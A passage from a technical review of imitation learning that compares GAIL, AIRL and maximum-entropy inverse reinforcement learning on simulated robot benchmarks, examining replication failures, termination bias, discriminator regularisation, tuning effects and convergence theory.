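|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Walker2d | 0.21 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.19 | 0.97 |
| Ant | 0.19 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.19 | 0.83 |
| Humanoid | 0.56 | 1.01 | 0.98 | not tested | not tested |

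Taken at face value, these results support MaxEnt IRL more strongly than the 2020 table does. GAIL scores lower than ML-IRL on every robot, and it makes little progress on Walker2d and Ant. The spreads that Zhang and colleagues report are far too small to explain the gap. On Walker2d, GAIL's return was 1,023 ± 82 and ML-IRL's was 5,182 ± 75.

The 2025 results confirm that this GAIL program gets these scores on this data, but they are not an independent replication. Siliang Zeng, Chenliang Li, Alfredo Garcia and Mingyi Hong worked on both papers, both teams took their demonstrations from Ni and colleagues' published data, and the GAIL scores are almost the same in each paper.

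How well that program represents GAIL is another matter. Ho and Ermon's GAIL matched the expert on Humanoid with every data set they tried, and Zeng and colleagues got 0.56. The older demonstrations were only about 50 steps long, while a single full trajectory can contain up to 1,000, so the weaker result didn't obviously come from having less data. (One trajectory does cover fewer starting positions than several short ones.)

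GAIL's returns on Walker2d and Ant were 1,113 and 1,154 in the 2022 comparison, and 1,023 and 1,108 in the 2025 one, all close to the 1,000 that these robots earn by standing still. Kostrikov and colleagues had found that Hopper learns to stay up under GAIL's original reward formula, −log(1 − D), even when the discriminator has learned nothing. If the GAIL program in these comparisons used that formula, its robots may have learned little more than to collect positive rewards by not falling. This is an inference from the averages, and watching the robots would settle it.

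For Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, the 2022 and 2025 papers report the same expert returns as Ni and colleagues, to the second decimal place. For HalfCheetah, they report 5,098, while Ni and colleagues report 12,427, so the expert must have changed. HalfCheetah scores therefore can't be compared across the papers, even as fractions of the expert return, because a slower runner may be easier to imitate.

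Both papers also tested IQ-Learn, which solves a version of the MaxEnt problem by learning a single soft Q function and deriving both the policy and the reward from it. Its training was unstable. Where Zeng and colleagues couldn't reproduce its published scores, they copied those scores into their table. Using GAIL's published scores in the same way would have made GAIL look much better on Humanoid.

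### Results that show parity or the reverse

Fu and colleagues compared AIRL with GAIL when they introduced AIRL in 2017. They used 50 demonstrations per task, five runs per method, and TRPO for both methods and for the expert. The table gives average returns, and higher is better even where the numbers are negative.

| Method | Pendulum | Ant | Swimmer | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | −226.0 | 1,358.7 | 140.2 | 1,642.8 |
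| AIRL | −204.7 | 1,238.6 | 139.1 | 1,839.8 |
| AIRL with state-only reward | −221.5 | 1,089.3 | 136.4 | 891.9 |
| Expert | −179.6 | 1,537.9 | 141.1 | 1,811.2 |

GAIL and AIRL each lead on two tasks, and Fu and colleagues call the difference negligible. They take this as evidence against Ho and Ermon's view that learning a reward is indirect and inefficient. But they also point out that both methods perform close to the best possible level. With 50 demonstrations and such a modest expert (Ni and colleagues' HalfCheetah expert earned nearly seven times the reward), a real difference between the methods might not show.

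AIRL isn't MaxEnt IRL either, although it is meant to recover a MaxEnt reward. The method in that paper most closely linked to MaxEnt IRL classifies whole trajectories. It did much worse than GAIL, scoring 461 on Ant and −671 on HalfCheetah.

The next table gives the mean and standard deviation of the normalised return (0 for a random policy, 1 for the expert) for each robot in the imitation library's benchmark.

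| Robot | GAIL | AIRL | Behavioural cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1.00 ± 0.05 | 0.98 ± 0.18 | 0.84 ± 0.06 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.96 ± 0.02 | 0.63 ± 0.41 | 0.92 ± 0.02 |
| Hopper | 0.94 ± 0.06 | 0.92 ± 0.37 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
| Swimmer | 0.85 ± 0.25 | 0.97 ± 0.03 | 0.94 ± 0.03 |
| Walker2d | 0.96 ± 0.04 | 0.46 ± 0.26 | 0.96 ± 0.02 |

AIRL's lower overall average comes largely from its bad runs. The *interquartile mean*, which leaves out the best and worst quarters of the runs, is 0.92 for AIRL and 0.96 for GAIL. The confidence intervals on the page are less useful, because the one for GAIL's interquartile mean, 0.965 to 0.970, excludes the mean itself, 0.957, which suggests a mistake in the calculation.

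This benchmark doesn't include MaxEnt IRL, so its results can't directly contradict those of Ni and colleagues. They do show that GAIL can learn to walk: it scored 0.96 on Walker2d and 1.00 on Ant, far above the 0.2 it got in the ML-IRL papers. The robot tasks here come from seals, where every episode has the same length, so merely staying upright gave GAIL no advantage.

### AIRL's own replication problem

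AIRL's scores, like GAIL's, depend heavily on who runs it. Ni and colleagues re-implemented AIRL with SAC in place of TRPO and tuned the learning rates and the amount of stored experience for each robot. It got at most 0.01 of the expert's return on Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, and 0.19 on HalfCheetah, and more demonstrations made no difference. Zeng and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues left AIRL out of their single-task tables because it performed so poorly even after a lot of tuning. Yet AIRL came close to the expert on Ant when it was run by the researchers who introduced it and by the library's developers.

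The way episodes end may again partly explain AIRL's poor results. AIRL's reward is usually negative early in training, so a robot can improve its total by falling over, which ends the episode. With four demonstrations, AIRL's return was 49 on Hopper and 9 on Walker2d. Both tasks give a bonus of 1 for each step upright, so returns that low suggest episodes of a few dozen steps at most. AIRL learned something only on HalfCheetah, whose episodes can't end early. In the library's benchmark, where no robot can end its episodes early, AIRL also works on Hopper and Ant.

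This can't fully explain AIRL's collapse, because 0.19 on HalfCheetah is still poor, and f-MAX-RKL learned to hop even though its reward can also turn negative. But the collapse in these papers is weak evidence against adversarial training in general, and it doesn't support MaxEnt methods either, since AIRL is the adversarial method that was supposed to recover a MaxEnt reward.

### What could explain an advantage

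MaxEnt IRL minimises a forward KL divergence and f-MAX-RKL a reverse one, so the direction of the divergence could explain the difference in their results. It is the only explanation that the published experiments come close to isolating, because Ni and colleagues ran f-IRL with three divergences and otherwise identical training. On Walker2d with one demonstration, f-IRL scored 0.90 with forward KL, 0.89 with reverse KL and 0.89 with Jensen–Shannon, the divergence that GAIL uses. On HalfCheetah the scores were 0.94, 0.95 and 0.93. The gaps were larger only on Ant, at 0.82, 0.63 and 0.77, but the scores there also varied widely between runs.

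The reverse-KL version of f-IRL and f-MAX-RKL both minimise the reverse KL divergence over states, but f-IRL gets 0.89 on Walker2d and f-MAX-RKL gets 0.49. The direction of the divergence therefore can't explain that gap.

f-IRL also rules out a simpler suspicion, that training a discriminator is itself the problem. In each round it trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's states from the learner's. It then uses the classifier's output to adjust a separate reward network, and the policy learns only from that network. The trouble with f-MAX-RKL, if it is a general one, more likely lies in feeding the discriminator's output straight to the policy.

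A policy can learn much more easily from a reward that changes slowly. On HalfCheetah, Ni and colleagues' MaxEnt IRL updates its reward once every ten episodes, or 10,000 steps. f-MAX-RKL updates its discriminator 100 times per 1,000 steps, about a thousand times as often.

Zeng and colleagues give a mathematical account of why slow changes help. Suppose that the policy improves by one step of soft policy iteration per round, and that each reward update moves the parameters by at most δ. Let eₖ be the largest difference in round k between the soft Q values of the current policy and those of the best policy for the current reward. Then

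eₖ ≤ γ eₖ₋₁ + 2Lδ,

where L measures how strongly the Q values depend on the reward parameters. The policy step shrinks the old error by the factor γ, and the reward step adds a new error. In the long run, the error settles at or below 2Lδ / (1 − γ), which is 200Lδ for γ = 0.99. Halving the reward steps halves this bound. Steps that are too small waste time, of course, and the proof balances the two by making the step size proportional to 1/√K for a run of K rounds.

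This result addresses the concern that Ni and colleagues' shortcut would give the wrong gradient because the policy lags behind the reward. The policy does lag, but the lag stays small if the reward changes slowly. However, the proof assumes exact Q values, while the experiments used SAC, which only estimates them. Zhang and colleagues criticised the earlier work for this and proved convergence with estimated values, for very wide two-layer networks and a finite set of actions. Their own experiments also used SAC, on robots with continuous actions.

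GAIL can't simply adopt the slow schedule, because its discriminator depends on the current policy and soon goes out of date if it is updated slowly. A MaxEnt reward has a fixed target, so it can be updated slowly, and this may be the main practical benefit of the MaxEnt objective. None of the experiments above tests this by changing only the schedule.

The policy in MaxEnt IRL trains for ten episodes between reward updates, and how well it trains in this inner loop strongly affects the results. *Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping* (2024) gives the inner loop's SAC learner access to the expert's data. With this change, on the four robots from Ni and colleagues' comparison, MaxEnt IRL reached 70% of the expert's performance about 2 times as fast on HalfCheetah, 2.6 times on Ant, 3.4 times on Walker2d and 18 times on Hopper. These gains are comparable to the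 largest produced by changing the imitation method, so a measured difference between two methods can easily be due to their inner loops.

The learning curves in the same work understate how much practice its MaxEnt baseline used. Each round used 5,000 steps to train the policy and another 10,000 to collect the learner's states for the reward update, but the curves include only the first 5,000. GAIL uses the same steps for both purposes, so a reader who compared the two methods' curves would underestimate MaxEnt IRL's practice by two thirds. Ni and colleagues' claim that MaxEnt IRL converges much faster than f-MAX-RKL on most robots needs to be checked for this undercount before anyone relies on it for a physical robot.

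Using SAC as the reinforcement learning algorithm for every method may not suit both families equally. SAC learns its Q values gradually from stored experience, so when the discriminator changes, those values still reflect the old reward. TRPO, which GAIL and AIRL originally used, collects new data for every update. GAIL and AIRL performed equally well when Fu and colleagues ran both with TRPO, but AIRL collapsed when others ran it with SAC. This is consistent with outdated Q values being the cause, but the studies also differed in their demonstrations, experts and reward inputs. Adversarial training can work with SAC, since f-MAX-RKL scored over 0.9 on Hopper with it.

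Ni and colleagues restricted every reward and discriminator to states so that the rewards would transfer to other robots. This restriction may have hurt the adversarial methods more than the others. In the 2017 results, it cut AIRL's return on HalfCheetah from 1,840 to 892. Zeng and colleagues found no such drop for ML-IRL, which did slightly better without actions on HalfCheetah and Humanoid and slightly worse on the other three robots. The restriction could therefore explain some of f-MAX-RKL's shortfall on HalfCheetah, and running f-MAX-RKL with actions in the same program would show how much.

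A MaxEnt reward network can learn whether to reward or penalize staying up, which keeps the episode going, while GAIL's reward formula fixes the sign in advance. In the 2022 results, GAIL trails the state-only version of ML-IRL by about 0.6 on Walker2d and Ant, where standing still earns reward, and by 0.23 on HalfCheetah, where episodes can't end early. This pattern suggests that the bias from the fixed sign accounts for much of the gap on Walker2d and Ant. Hopper fits the pattern less well, since its episodes can also end early but GAIL trails by only 0.08.

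According to Ni and colleagues, the adversarial methods were tuned more than f-IRL, which used one set of parameters for all four robots apart from a larger reward network for Ant. f-MAX-RKL needed a search over the scale of the reward and the strength of a penalty on the discriminator's gradient. It also worked only with normalised inputs on Ant, Hopper and Walker2d, and only with unnormalised inputs on HalfCheetah. This sensitivity is a disadvantage for someone with a physical robot and no time for searches, even if the best settings would have closed the performance gap.

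This sensitivity also makes the scores harder to interpret. A method's result in a rival's paper is a lower limit on what it can do, and can be far below it. The papers on ML-IRL describe considerable effort to make AIRL work, but their main texts mention no comparable effort for GAIL. Cloning may have been at a similar disadvantage in the 2020 comparison, where it got 0.02 of the expert's return on HalfCheetah with 16 full demonstrations. Ho and Ermon had found that cloning does well on that robot with enough data, and it scored 0.92 in the library's benchmark.

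## Why GAIL results are hard to replicate

On Walker2d, GAIL scores 0.96 in the imitation library's benchmark and about 0.2 in the two ML-IRL papers. The original code still worked a year after publication, at least on easy tasks. Most replication problems arise when someone reimplements GAIL from the published description or compares it with other methods under new conditions.

### Rerunning the original code

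Ho and Ermon released their code, and *OpenAI's Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning Code* (Seita, 2017) explains how to run it. Seita had to install old libraries, write new plotting code, and leave out the two-link pendulum because that version of the task no longer existed. The results on the pole-balancing and hill-climbing tasks were comparable with the published ones, except that GAIL did poorly at balancing the pole with 7 or 10 demonstrations. More data shouldn't make performance worse, and Seita hoped the dip was random noise. Each result covers seven training runs, so a couple of bad runs could have caused it.

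Seita called the code robust but left the harder tasks for later, so this rerun doesn't confirm any of GAIL's results on walking robots. Ho and Ermon report in their appendix that the scores for the pole, car, pendulum and reaching tasks cover seven trained policies each. They don't list the five walking and running robots there, which suggests that each of those robots' scores came from a single training run. Such a score can be accurate but still hard to match if other random seeds would have given very different scores.

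### Building a new version

In a University of Cambridge coursework report, *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning Benchmarking and Investigative Explorations*, Liu had much less success with newer programs, mainly the imitation library. GAIL learned nothing on HalfCheetah, where behavioural cloning came close to the expert. On the two-link pendulum, it reached the expert's level and then fell back to the level of a random policy. It collapsed in a similar way on LunarLander, a spacecraft-landing task, but on Hopper it earned about three times the expert's return.

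Liu gives several possible reasons. The programs ran with default settings and on newer versions of the tasks. Some experiments used fewer demonstrations than the original because the computer ran out of memory, and many of the experts were only partly trained. Liu used default settings because Liu believed Ho and Ermon had not published official code, but they had, and Seita ran it in 2017.

The Hopper result is hard to interpret because the learner scored three times as high as the weak experts it imitated, when good imitation should produce a similar score. The extra return may come from termination bias, since the imitation library's GAIL also favoured long episodes in DERAIL.

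The largest difference from Ho and Ermon's experiments may be the amount of practice, which Liu doesn't mention. Liu's Hopper run ended after 200,000 steps, and an appendix shows the HalfCheetah learner after 50,000. Ho and Ermon collected 50,000 steps in every round, so Liu's HalfCheetah learner had about as much practice as theirs got before its first update.

Other users of the same library have not had this trouble. In *C-GAIL*, Luo, Pearce and colleagues (2024) ran the library's GAIL implementation on HalfCheetah and got a return of 3,293, against 3,465 for the expert. Liu's failures are therefore weak evidence about GAIL itself, and better evidence about the results a newcomer gets with the published description, the default settings and a limited computer.

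### Fifty design choices

Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, measured how much such settings matter. They implemented more than 50 design choices in one program and trained over 500,000 agents across ten tasks. The tasks used the five walking and running robots and a simulated five-fingered hand that turned a pen, opened a door or hammered a nail. The door and hammer tasks each appeared twice, once with demonstrations from a trained program and once with demonstrations from people.

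The team drew the settings at random instead of changing one at a time, because the best value of one setting often depends on another. For each option, they reported the 95th percentile of the scores. A user who tried 13 random combinations and kept the best would have about an even chance of reaching that score, since the chance that all 13 fall below it is 0.95¹³ ≈ 0.51. The score averages performance over all of training, so it favours methods that learn quickly.

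One of the most influential choices was whether to normalise the observations, which means rescaling each input to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This often mattered more than the reward formula or the reinforcement learning algorithm, and it could greatly improve or damage performance depending on the task. A description of GAIL that omits this step may therefore not be enough to replicate its results. f-MAX-RKL was similarly sensitive to normalisation in Ni and colleagues' tests.

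The choice of reinforcement learning algorithm also had a large effect. SAC and two other methods that reuse stored experience performed about equally well, while PPO, which mostly learns from fresh data, needed much more interaction with the environment. The log π term that AIRL adds to its discriminator hurt performance, mainly because it works badly with SAC. This probably explains some of AIRL's conflicting scores. Hiding the expert's actions from the discriminator lowered performance only slightly on most tasks, so Ni and colleagues' restriction to states is less likely to explain f-MAX-RKL's poor results.

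Some choices interacted in ways that could easily mislead researchers running a smaller study. Without any *regularisation* (techniques that keep a network from fitting its data too closely), the discriminator did best with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, which is 100 to 300 times lower than the best rate for the policy. With most regularisers, the discriminator's learning rate hardly mattered. A team that tested regularisers at an ordinary learning rate could conclude that GAIL can't work without them, while one that used the very low rate could conclude that they are almost useless.

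### Demonstrations from people

Several of Orsini and colleagues' conclusions changed when the demonstrations came from people instead of trained programs. AIRL's reward formula, log D − log(1 − D), worked best with the programs' demonstrations, while GAIL's original formula, −log(1 − D), worked best with human ones. Showing the discriminator the actions as well as the states usually helped with the programs' demonstrations but made results worse with human ones. Smaller discriminators, lower learning rates and more regularisation also worked better with human demonstrations.

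Orsini and colleagues suggest that the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which the original formula minimises, suits human data because it is bounded. The reverse KL divergence, which AIRL's formula minimises, places an unlimited penalty on anything the learner does that the expert never does. A learner may be unable to avoid this penalty when imitating people, who may, for instance, pause to think and then act quickly.

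But the recordings also differed in that people could end an episode when they considered the task done. The learner always had to fill 200 steps, so it could not have matched their behaviour exactly. Some of the hammer demonstrations had low returns and were probably failures. These differences could account for part of the reversal, and two tasks are too few to separate them from the effects of human behaviour. Even so, the experts in the robot comparisons of MaxEnt IRL with adversarial methods were all trained programs, so the same ranking may not hold for human demonstrations.

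### A ranking that reversed

Arulkumaran and Lillrank changed their ranking between two versions of the same study. In 2021, their main recommendation was to consider non-adversarial methods, but in the revised version they found that GAIL performed consistently well. The table gives average returns from the revised version over ten seeds, excluding the best and worst quarters of the runs.

| Method and number of demonstrations | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
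|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, 5 | 588 | 52 | 701 | 909 |
| AdRIL, 5 | 1,192 | 37 | 3,584 | 169 |
| PWIL, 5 | 3,168 | 10,776 | 3,530 | 3,679 |
| GAIL, 5 | 5,439 | 11,239 | 3,518 | 5,110 |
| Cloning, 25 | 4,698 | 5,551 | 3,272 | 4,956 |
| AdRIL, 25 | 5,246 | 11,244 | 3,580 | 4,963 |
| PWIL, 25 | 5,040 | 10,786 | 3,418 | 3,855 |
| GAIL, 25 | 5,558 | 11,392 | 3,468 | 5,056 |

PWIL and AdRIL train a policy with reinforcement learning but without a discriminator network. PWIL rewards the learner for staying close to the expert's state-action pairs. AdRIL gives a positive reward to the expert's pairs, zero reward to the learner's recent pairs, and a negative reward to pairs from its older policies. GAIL's lead is largest with five demonstrations. With 25, AdRIL nearly matches GAIL, and behavioral cloning is competitive on every task except HalfCheetah.

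Both versions of the study gave every method the same tuning budget, so unequal tuning doesn't explain the reversal. But the reinforcement learning algorithm changed: the first version trained its policies only on fresh data, as the original GAIL did, while the revised version used SAC with stored experience. Several teams had already spent years adapting GAIL to stored experience, and the revised version included their improvements. It also let the tuning program choose among three reward formulas, several loss functions and several regularisers. The "GAIL" in the table is therefore the best member of a family that includes parts of AIRL and FAIRL.

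Three competing methods, DRIL, GMMIL and RED, had worked with fresh data, but Arulkumaran and Lillrank could not get them to work with SAC despite considerable effort. DRIL and RED compute their rewards from models trained only on the expert's data, before the learner starts, so a reward that changes during training can't have caused their failure. Evidently, methods without an adversarial part can also fail when the reinforcement learning algorithm changes.

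The revised scores also affect the comparison with MaxEnt IRL. GAIL earned over 5,000 on Walker2d and Ant with five demonstrations, against about 1,000 with one demonstration in the ML-IRL papers, which also used SAC. The two results don't strictly conflict, because the number of demonstrations differs, but the low scores look more like the product of a particular version of GAIL than a limit of the method. Arulkumaran and Lillrank didn't test MaxEnt IRL, so their results can't show which method would score higher if both had this much tuning.

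Tuning on this scale also depends on the true reward, which users normally lack. Arulkumaran and Lillrank gave each method 30 trials per number of demonstrations and used the true reward to choose the settings. Hussenot, Andrychowicz and colleagues point out in *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning* that choosing settings this way is unrealistic, because someone who had the true reward could train a policy on it directly. The learned reward is a poor substitute, because in the failed runs of DRIL, GMMIL and RED it rose during training just as it would have in a successful run.

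### A discriminator that learns too quickly

GAIL's reward changes as the discriminator learns, and in the two-action example this alone made a learner overshoot and reverse. Modern versions also train a *critic*, a network that estimates the Q values from which the policy learns. Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis (2020), in *Lipschitzness Is All You Need To Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, describe this as two linked optimisation problems. The policy trains against the discriminator in one and against the critic in the other, and the critic's estimates depend on the discriminator's rewards. They found the combination very unstable and highly sensitive to its settings.

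Training can run into trouble in the first few rounds, when the learner behaves so differently from the expert that the discriminator can tell them apart almost perfectly. Suppose D, the discriminator's estimate of the probability that an action came from the expert, is 0.001 for one bad action and 0.01 for a somewhat better one. With the reward −log(1 − D), these actions earn about 0.001 and 0.010, so the policy gains almost nothing by choosing the better one, even though its D is ten times as high.

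A discriminator trained on few demonstrations can also memorise them. If the expert applied a torque of 0.50 to a joint and the learner applied 0.52, an unrestricted network could learn to output 0.99 for the first and 0.01 for the second. The rewards would be 4.6 and 0.01, and the critic would have to fit this large difference between two nearly identical actions. If the discriminator's output can't change by more than its input does, the two outputs can differ by at most 0.02. Outputs of 0.51 and 0.49, for example, give rewards of 0.71 and 0.67, so the learner's action earns almost as much as the expert's.

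A function with a limit on its slope is called *Lipschitz-continuous*. The usual way to encourage this in GAIL is a *gradient penalty*, which adds

λ E[(‖∇D(s, a)‖ − k)²]

to the discriminator's loss. The symbol ∇D stands for the slope of the output with respect to the state and action, k is the target size of that slope, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. *Spectral normalisation* works on the network's weights instead. It rescales each weight matrix so that no layer can increase the distance between two inputs.

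Blondé and colleagues think GAIL with stored experience needs the slope limit. In their experiments, a discriminator without it did worst of the versions they tried, and the gradient penalty beat the other regularisers. They also showed mathematically that sharp changes in the reward can accumulate over time steps and make the Q values vary without bound.

Orsini and colleagues disagree that the limit is necessary. On HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, with 30 seeds per setting, they got excellent results without an explicit regulariser, and adding one helped little or not at all. Regularisation helped on Humanoid and the hand tasks, and spectral normalisation was the best choice overall. Dropout and weight decay, two standard techniques from supervised learning, did about as well as the gradient penalty.

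In a revised version of their paper, Blondé and colleagues reply that dropout and weight decay also make a network smoother, so the success of these techniques supports the general idea. This is fair for those two techniques but doesn't explain the runs with no regulariser. The very low learning rate may explain those, since Orsini and colleagues suspect that it also acts as a regulariser. Both sets of results fit the weaker claim that something has to stop the discriminator from getting too far ahead of the policy, and that a slope limit is one of several ways to do this.

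The two teams also disagree about which reward formula works best, even though both corrected for the way episodes end. Blondé and colleagues got by far the best results with −log(1 − D), while Orsini and colleagues found AIRL's formula best on every task where the expert was a trained program.

### Reusing old experience

The original GAIL throws away each batch of experience after one policy update, so it needs a lot of practice. In *Sample-Efficient Imitation Learning via Generative Adversarial Nets*, Blondé and Kalousis (2019) kept past experience in a *replay buffer*, a store from which the program repeatedly draws samples. Kostrikov and colleagues did this at about the same time. Blondé and colleagues later reported that these changes cut the practice GAIL needs by a factor of up to 100.

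In theory, reusing old samples distorts the reward, because the discriminator compares the expert with a mixture of old policies instead of the current one. In the two-action example, suppose the learner has just reached the expert's 80% but the samples in its buffer contain A only 60% of the time. The ideal discriminator for those samples outputs a D of 0.57 for A and 0.33 for B, which gives rewards of 0.85 and 0.41. The higher reward for A pushes the learner to choose A more often, even though it already matches the expert.

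Importance weights could correct for this, but Kostrikov and colleagues found them unnecessary in practice. Blondé and Kalousis train the discriminator on both the newest batch and the stored data, and add a gradient penalty for stability. They saw no harm from replay buffers on their control tasks, although other researchers had reported harm in image GANs. In Orsini and colleagues' tests, the discriminator did best with the largest buffers.

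Blondé and colleagues also recalculate each stored step's reward with the latest discriminator every time they use that step. This removes outdated rewards from the buffer, but the critic's Q values still reflect what it learned from earlier rewards.

### Narrow imitation and thinned-out data

GAIL can also inherit mode collapse from GANs and reproduce only one of the behaviours in the demonstrations. Single-task scores often don't reflect this, because a robot that has learned only one good way to run still gets the top score. Mode collapse is more likely to matter with human demonstrations, which tend to be more varied than those of one trained program.

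One remedy is to train several policies and rewards together. Henderson (2017), in *Reproducibility and Reusability in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did this with OptionGAN, using demonstrations from environments with different dynamics. OptionGAN significantly outperformed the version with a single policy and reward in a new environment. That experiment tests transfer between environments, so it is only indirect evidence about mode collapse within one task.

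The demonstrations are another source of confusion. Arulkumaran and Lillrank point out that Ho and Ermon's were so short because they had been subsampled from longer recordings. Orsini and colleagues also subsampled, keeping every 20th pair, which leaves 50 from a full episode of 1,000 steps. Fifty pairs spread over a whole episode cover many more situations than 50 consecutive ones, so datasets with the same number of pairs can give a learner different amounts of information.

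Subsampling also makes GAIL look better relative to cloning, which depends entirely on the recorded pairs and improves when it gets all of them. In Arulkumaran and Lillrank's revised comparison, which kept every step, cloning became competitive on three robots with 25 demonstrations. It was still far behind GAIL with five demonstrations, so subsampling can't explain all of GAIL's advantage. In nearly all of the work they reviewed, researchers had trained their own experts, which was another difference between studies. They removed it from their comparison by using a public set of demonstrations.

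### Too few training runs

Some of GAIL's variability comes from reinforcement learning in general. Henderson's thesis shows that results from policy gradient methods, such as TRPO and PPO, are hard to reproduce even when the methods train on the true reward. Henderson examined the effects of network size, reward scale, random seed and codebase. A GAIL experiment has this variability as well as the variability of the discriminator.

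A small number of runs can hide a method's unreliability. If a method fails in one run out of five on average, three runs will show no failures about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51), and ten runs will show none about 11% of the time. Ni et al. and Zhang et al. used three seeds per setting, so their averages give little information about how often any method fails.

Teams also record scores at different points in training. Seita reports that Ho and Ermon's program evaluates GAIL's policy from the last round of training, but for behavioral cloning it picks the policy that did best on held-out data. A late collapse like the ones Liu saw would therefore lower GAIL's score by the full drop in performance. It would lower the score less in Orsini and colleagues' study, which averages ten evaluations spread over the run.

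### What theory guarantees

Few of the known convergence proofs for GAIL apply to a realistic training run. Luo and colleagues summarise the earlier work, which includes a proof that GAIL converges to a stationary point, where further training no longer changes anything. The policy at that point may be poor. Proofs that GAIL reaches the expert's policy need strong assumptions, such as independent samples and linear dynamics, or an objective with a single well-defined peak. Consecutive moments in a robot's run aren't independent, and neural networks don't give such an objective.

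Luo and colleagues used *control theory*, the mathematics of keeping systems such as engines or aircraft steady, to show that GAIL's entropy bonus prevents training from settling with the policy equal to the expert's and D at 0.5 everywhere. They described the training of the policy and the discriminator with differential equations. When D is 0.5 everywhere, the discriminator's reward is the same everywhere, so only the entropy bonus still influences the policy, pushing it towards more random behaviour.

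The proof doesn't rule out convergence, because training can still settle somewhere else, as it did at 61% in the two-action example. The problem also disappears without the entropy bonus. Ho and Ermon left the bonus out of most of their experiments, so the proof can't explain any instability in those. The proof is more relevant to versions of GAIL that use SAC.

Their remedy, C-GAIL, adds a correction to each side of the training. For a simplified problem that looks only one step ahead, they proved that a learner that starts close enough to the expert's policy will converge to it. But the policy's correction requires the expert's action probabilities, which are exactly what GAIL is trying to learn. The practical version therefore leaves it out and keeps only the discriminator's correction, a penalty of

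(k/2) (D(s, a) − ½)²

averaged over the expert's and the learner's state-action pairs. This version has no convergence guarantee, even for the simplified problem.

The penalty makes the discriminator less confident but doesn't change which action gets the higher reward. When the learner in the two-action example picks each action half the time, A's reward is 0.62 higher than B's under the ideal discriminator. With k = 10, the largest value Luo and colleagues tested, the difference falls to 0.19, so the policy still shifts towards A, but less strongly.

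In experiments the penalty worked well. The table gives mean returns and standard deviations for GAIL from the imitation library, with and without it.

| Robot | GAIL | C-GAIL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2,087 ± 187 | 2,411 ± 21 | 2,408 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,293 ± 239 | 3,435 ± 50 | 3,465 |
| Hopper | 2,579 ± 85 | 2,636 ± 8 | 2,631 |
| Swimmer | 295 ± 3 | 298 ± 0 | 298 |
| Walker2d | 2,589 ± 121 | 2,633 ± 12 | 2,631 |

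Average returns rise only a little, except on Ant, but the spread shrinks by a factor of about five on HalfCheetah and about ten on Hopper and Walker2d. For replication, the smaller spread is the more useful change. (The same experiments gave AIRL a return of −121 on Ant, where the library's own benchmark has it close to the expert.)

Luo and colleagues also added the penalty to Kostrikov and colleagues' version of GAIL and tested it with five seeds. With the penalty, training converged about five times as fast on Hopper and twice as fast on HalfCheetah. Swings in the return were less than a third as large on Walker2d and about a tenth as large on Ant. This version of GAIL uses TD3, a reinforcement learning algorithm without an entropy bonus, so the penalty can't have fixed the problem identified in the proof. It more likely helped by slowing the discriminator's training, as gradient penalties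 and low learning rates do.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent results are still mixed. GAIL did badly in Zhang and colleagues' 2025 comparison and in the 2026 KlaskTron-IL benchmark. In KlaskTron-IL, the discriminator was uncertain while the learner was still bad, so remedies that hold the discriminator's output D near 0.5 may not produce a good learner.

A driving study had a better outcome. In *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks*, Mohan, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained cloning models and a GAIL-style model to predict a car's next 20 positions, using recordings from intersections in Ingolstadt, Germany. On undisturbed data, the models were about equally accurate, with an average error below 0.08. When the team deliberately disturbed the inputs, errors rose by a metre or more, and the GAIL-style model had no consistent advantage.

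This does not show that GAIL's training has become stable. The GAIL-style model learned from the recordings alone, without interacting with an environment, and its training included the same supervised loss that cloning uses. That loss could have produced the good predictions with little contribution from the discriminator.

### Which problems MaxEnt IRL shares

The reward in MaxEnt IRL also changes during training, although more slowly in Ni and colleagues' version. The critic in the SAC inner loop can have outdated value estimates, as GAIL's can.

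Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning has no discriminator that can become too accurate early in training, but a neural reward can grow to extreme values for a similar reason. While the expert's states are easy to separate from the learner's, raising the reward of the former and lowering that of the latter always improves the objective. The limits on Ni and colleagues' reward and the penalties in guided cost learning serve much the same purpose as GAIL's regularisers.

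Using the forward KL divergence should in principle reduce mode collapse, but the policy network limits this benefit. A standard SAC policy samples actions from a single bell-shaped distribution, so a learner that has to cover two distinct actions in the same state may choose actions between them.

Random seeds, expert quality, subsampling and observation scaling affect both GAIL and MaxEnt IRL. MaxEnt IRL's returns on Ant with one demonstration varied as widely as many of GAIL's. The tabular version of MaxEnt IRL has a separate replication problem because a flaw in the 2008 paper has been widely copied.

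The neural version of MaxEnt IRL has had much less independent testing than GAIL. Orsini and colleagues left it out, as did Arulkumaran and Lillrank, and much of the evidence for it comes from teams that introduced closely related methods and used the same demonstrations. Many people have failed to get GAIL to work partly because so many have tried it.

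## What each method recovers: a reusable reward or a policy

Both methods produce a policy that can do the demonstrated task. MaxEnt IRL also produces a reward function, which is most useful when conditions change. If a bridge closes in Pittsburgh, a record of how often taxi drivers took each route doesn't show where they will go instead, but an estimate of how much they mind extra miles and hard left turns does. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) cites the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 warning that people adjust their decisions when regulations change, so a model fitted to their old decisions can't predict the effect of new regulations. A reward helps with such predictions only if it reflects what the expert wanted, and reproducing the expert's behaviour is weaker evidence of that than it seems.

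### Why GAIL's discriminator is not a reward to keep

GAIL also computes a reward, −log(1 − D), where D is the discriminator's output, so a user could save the last discriminator and train a new policy with that reward. Fu and colleagues call the discriminator unsuitable as a reward because it is trained to distinguish the expert from the current policy, and the reward becomes nearly constant as the policy approaches the expert's behavior.

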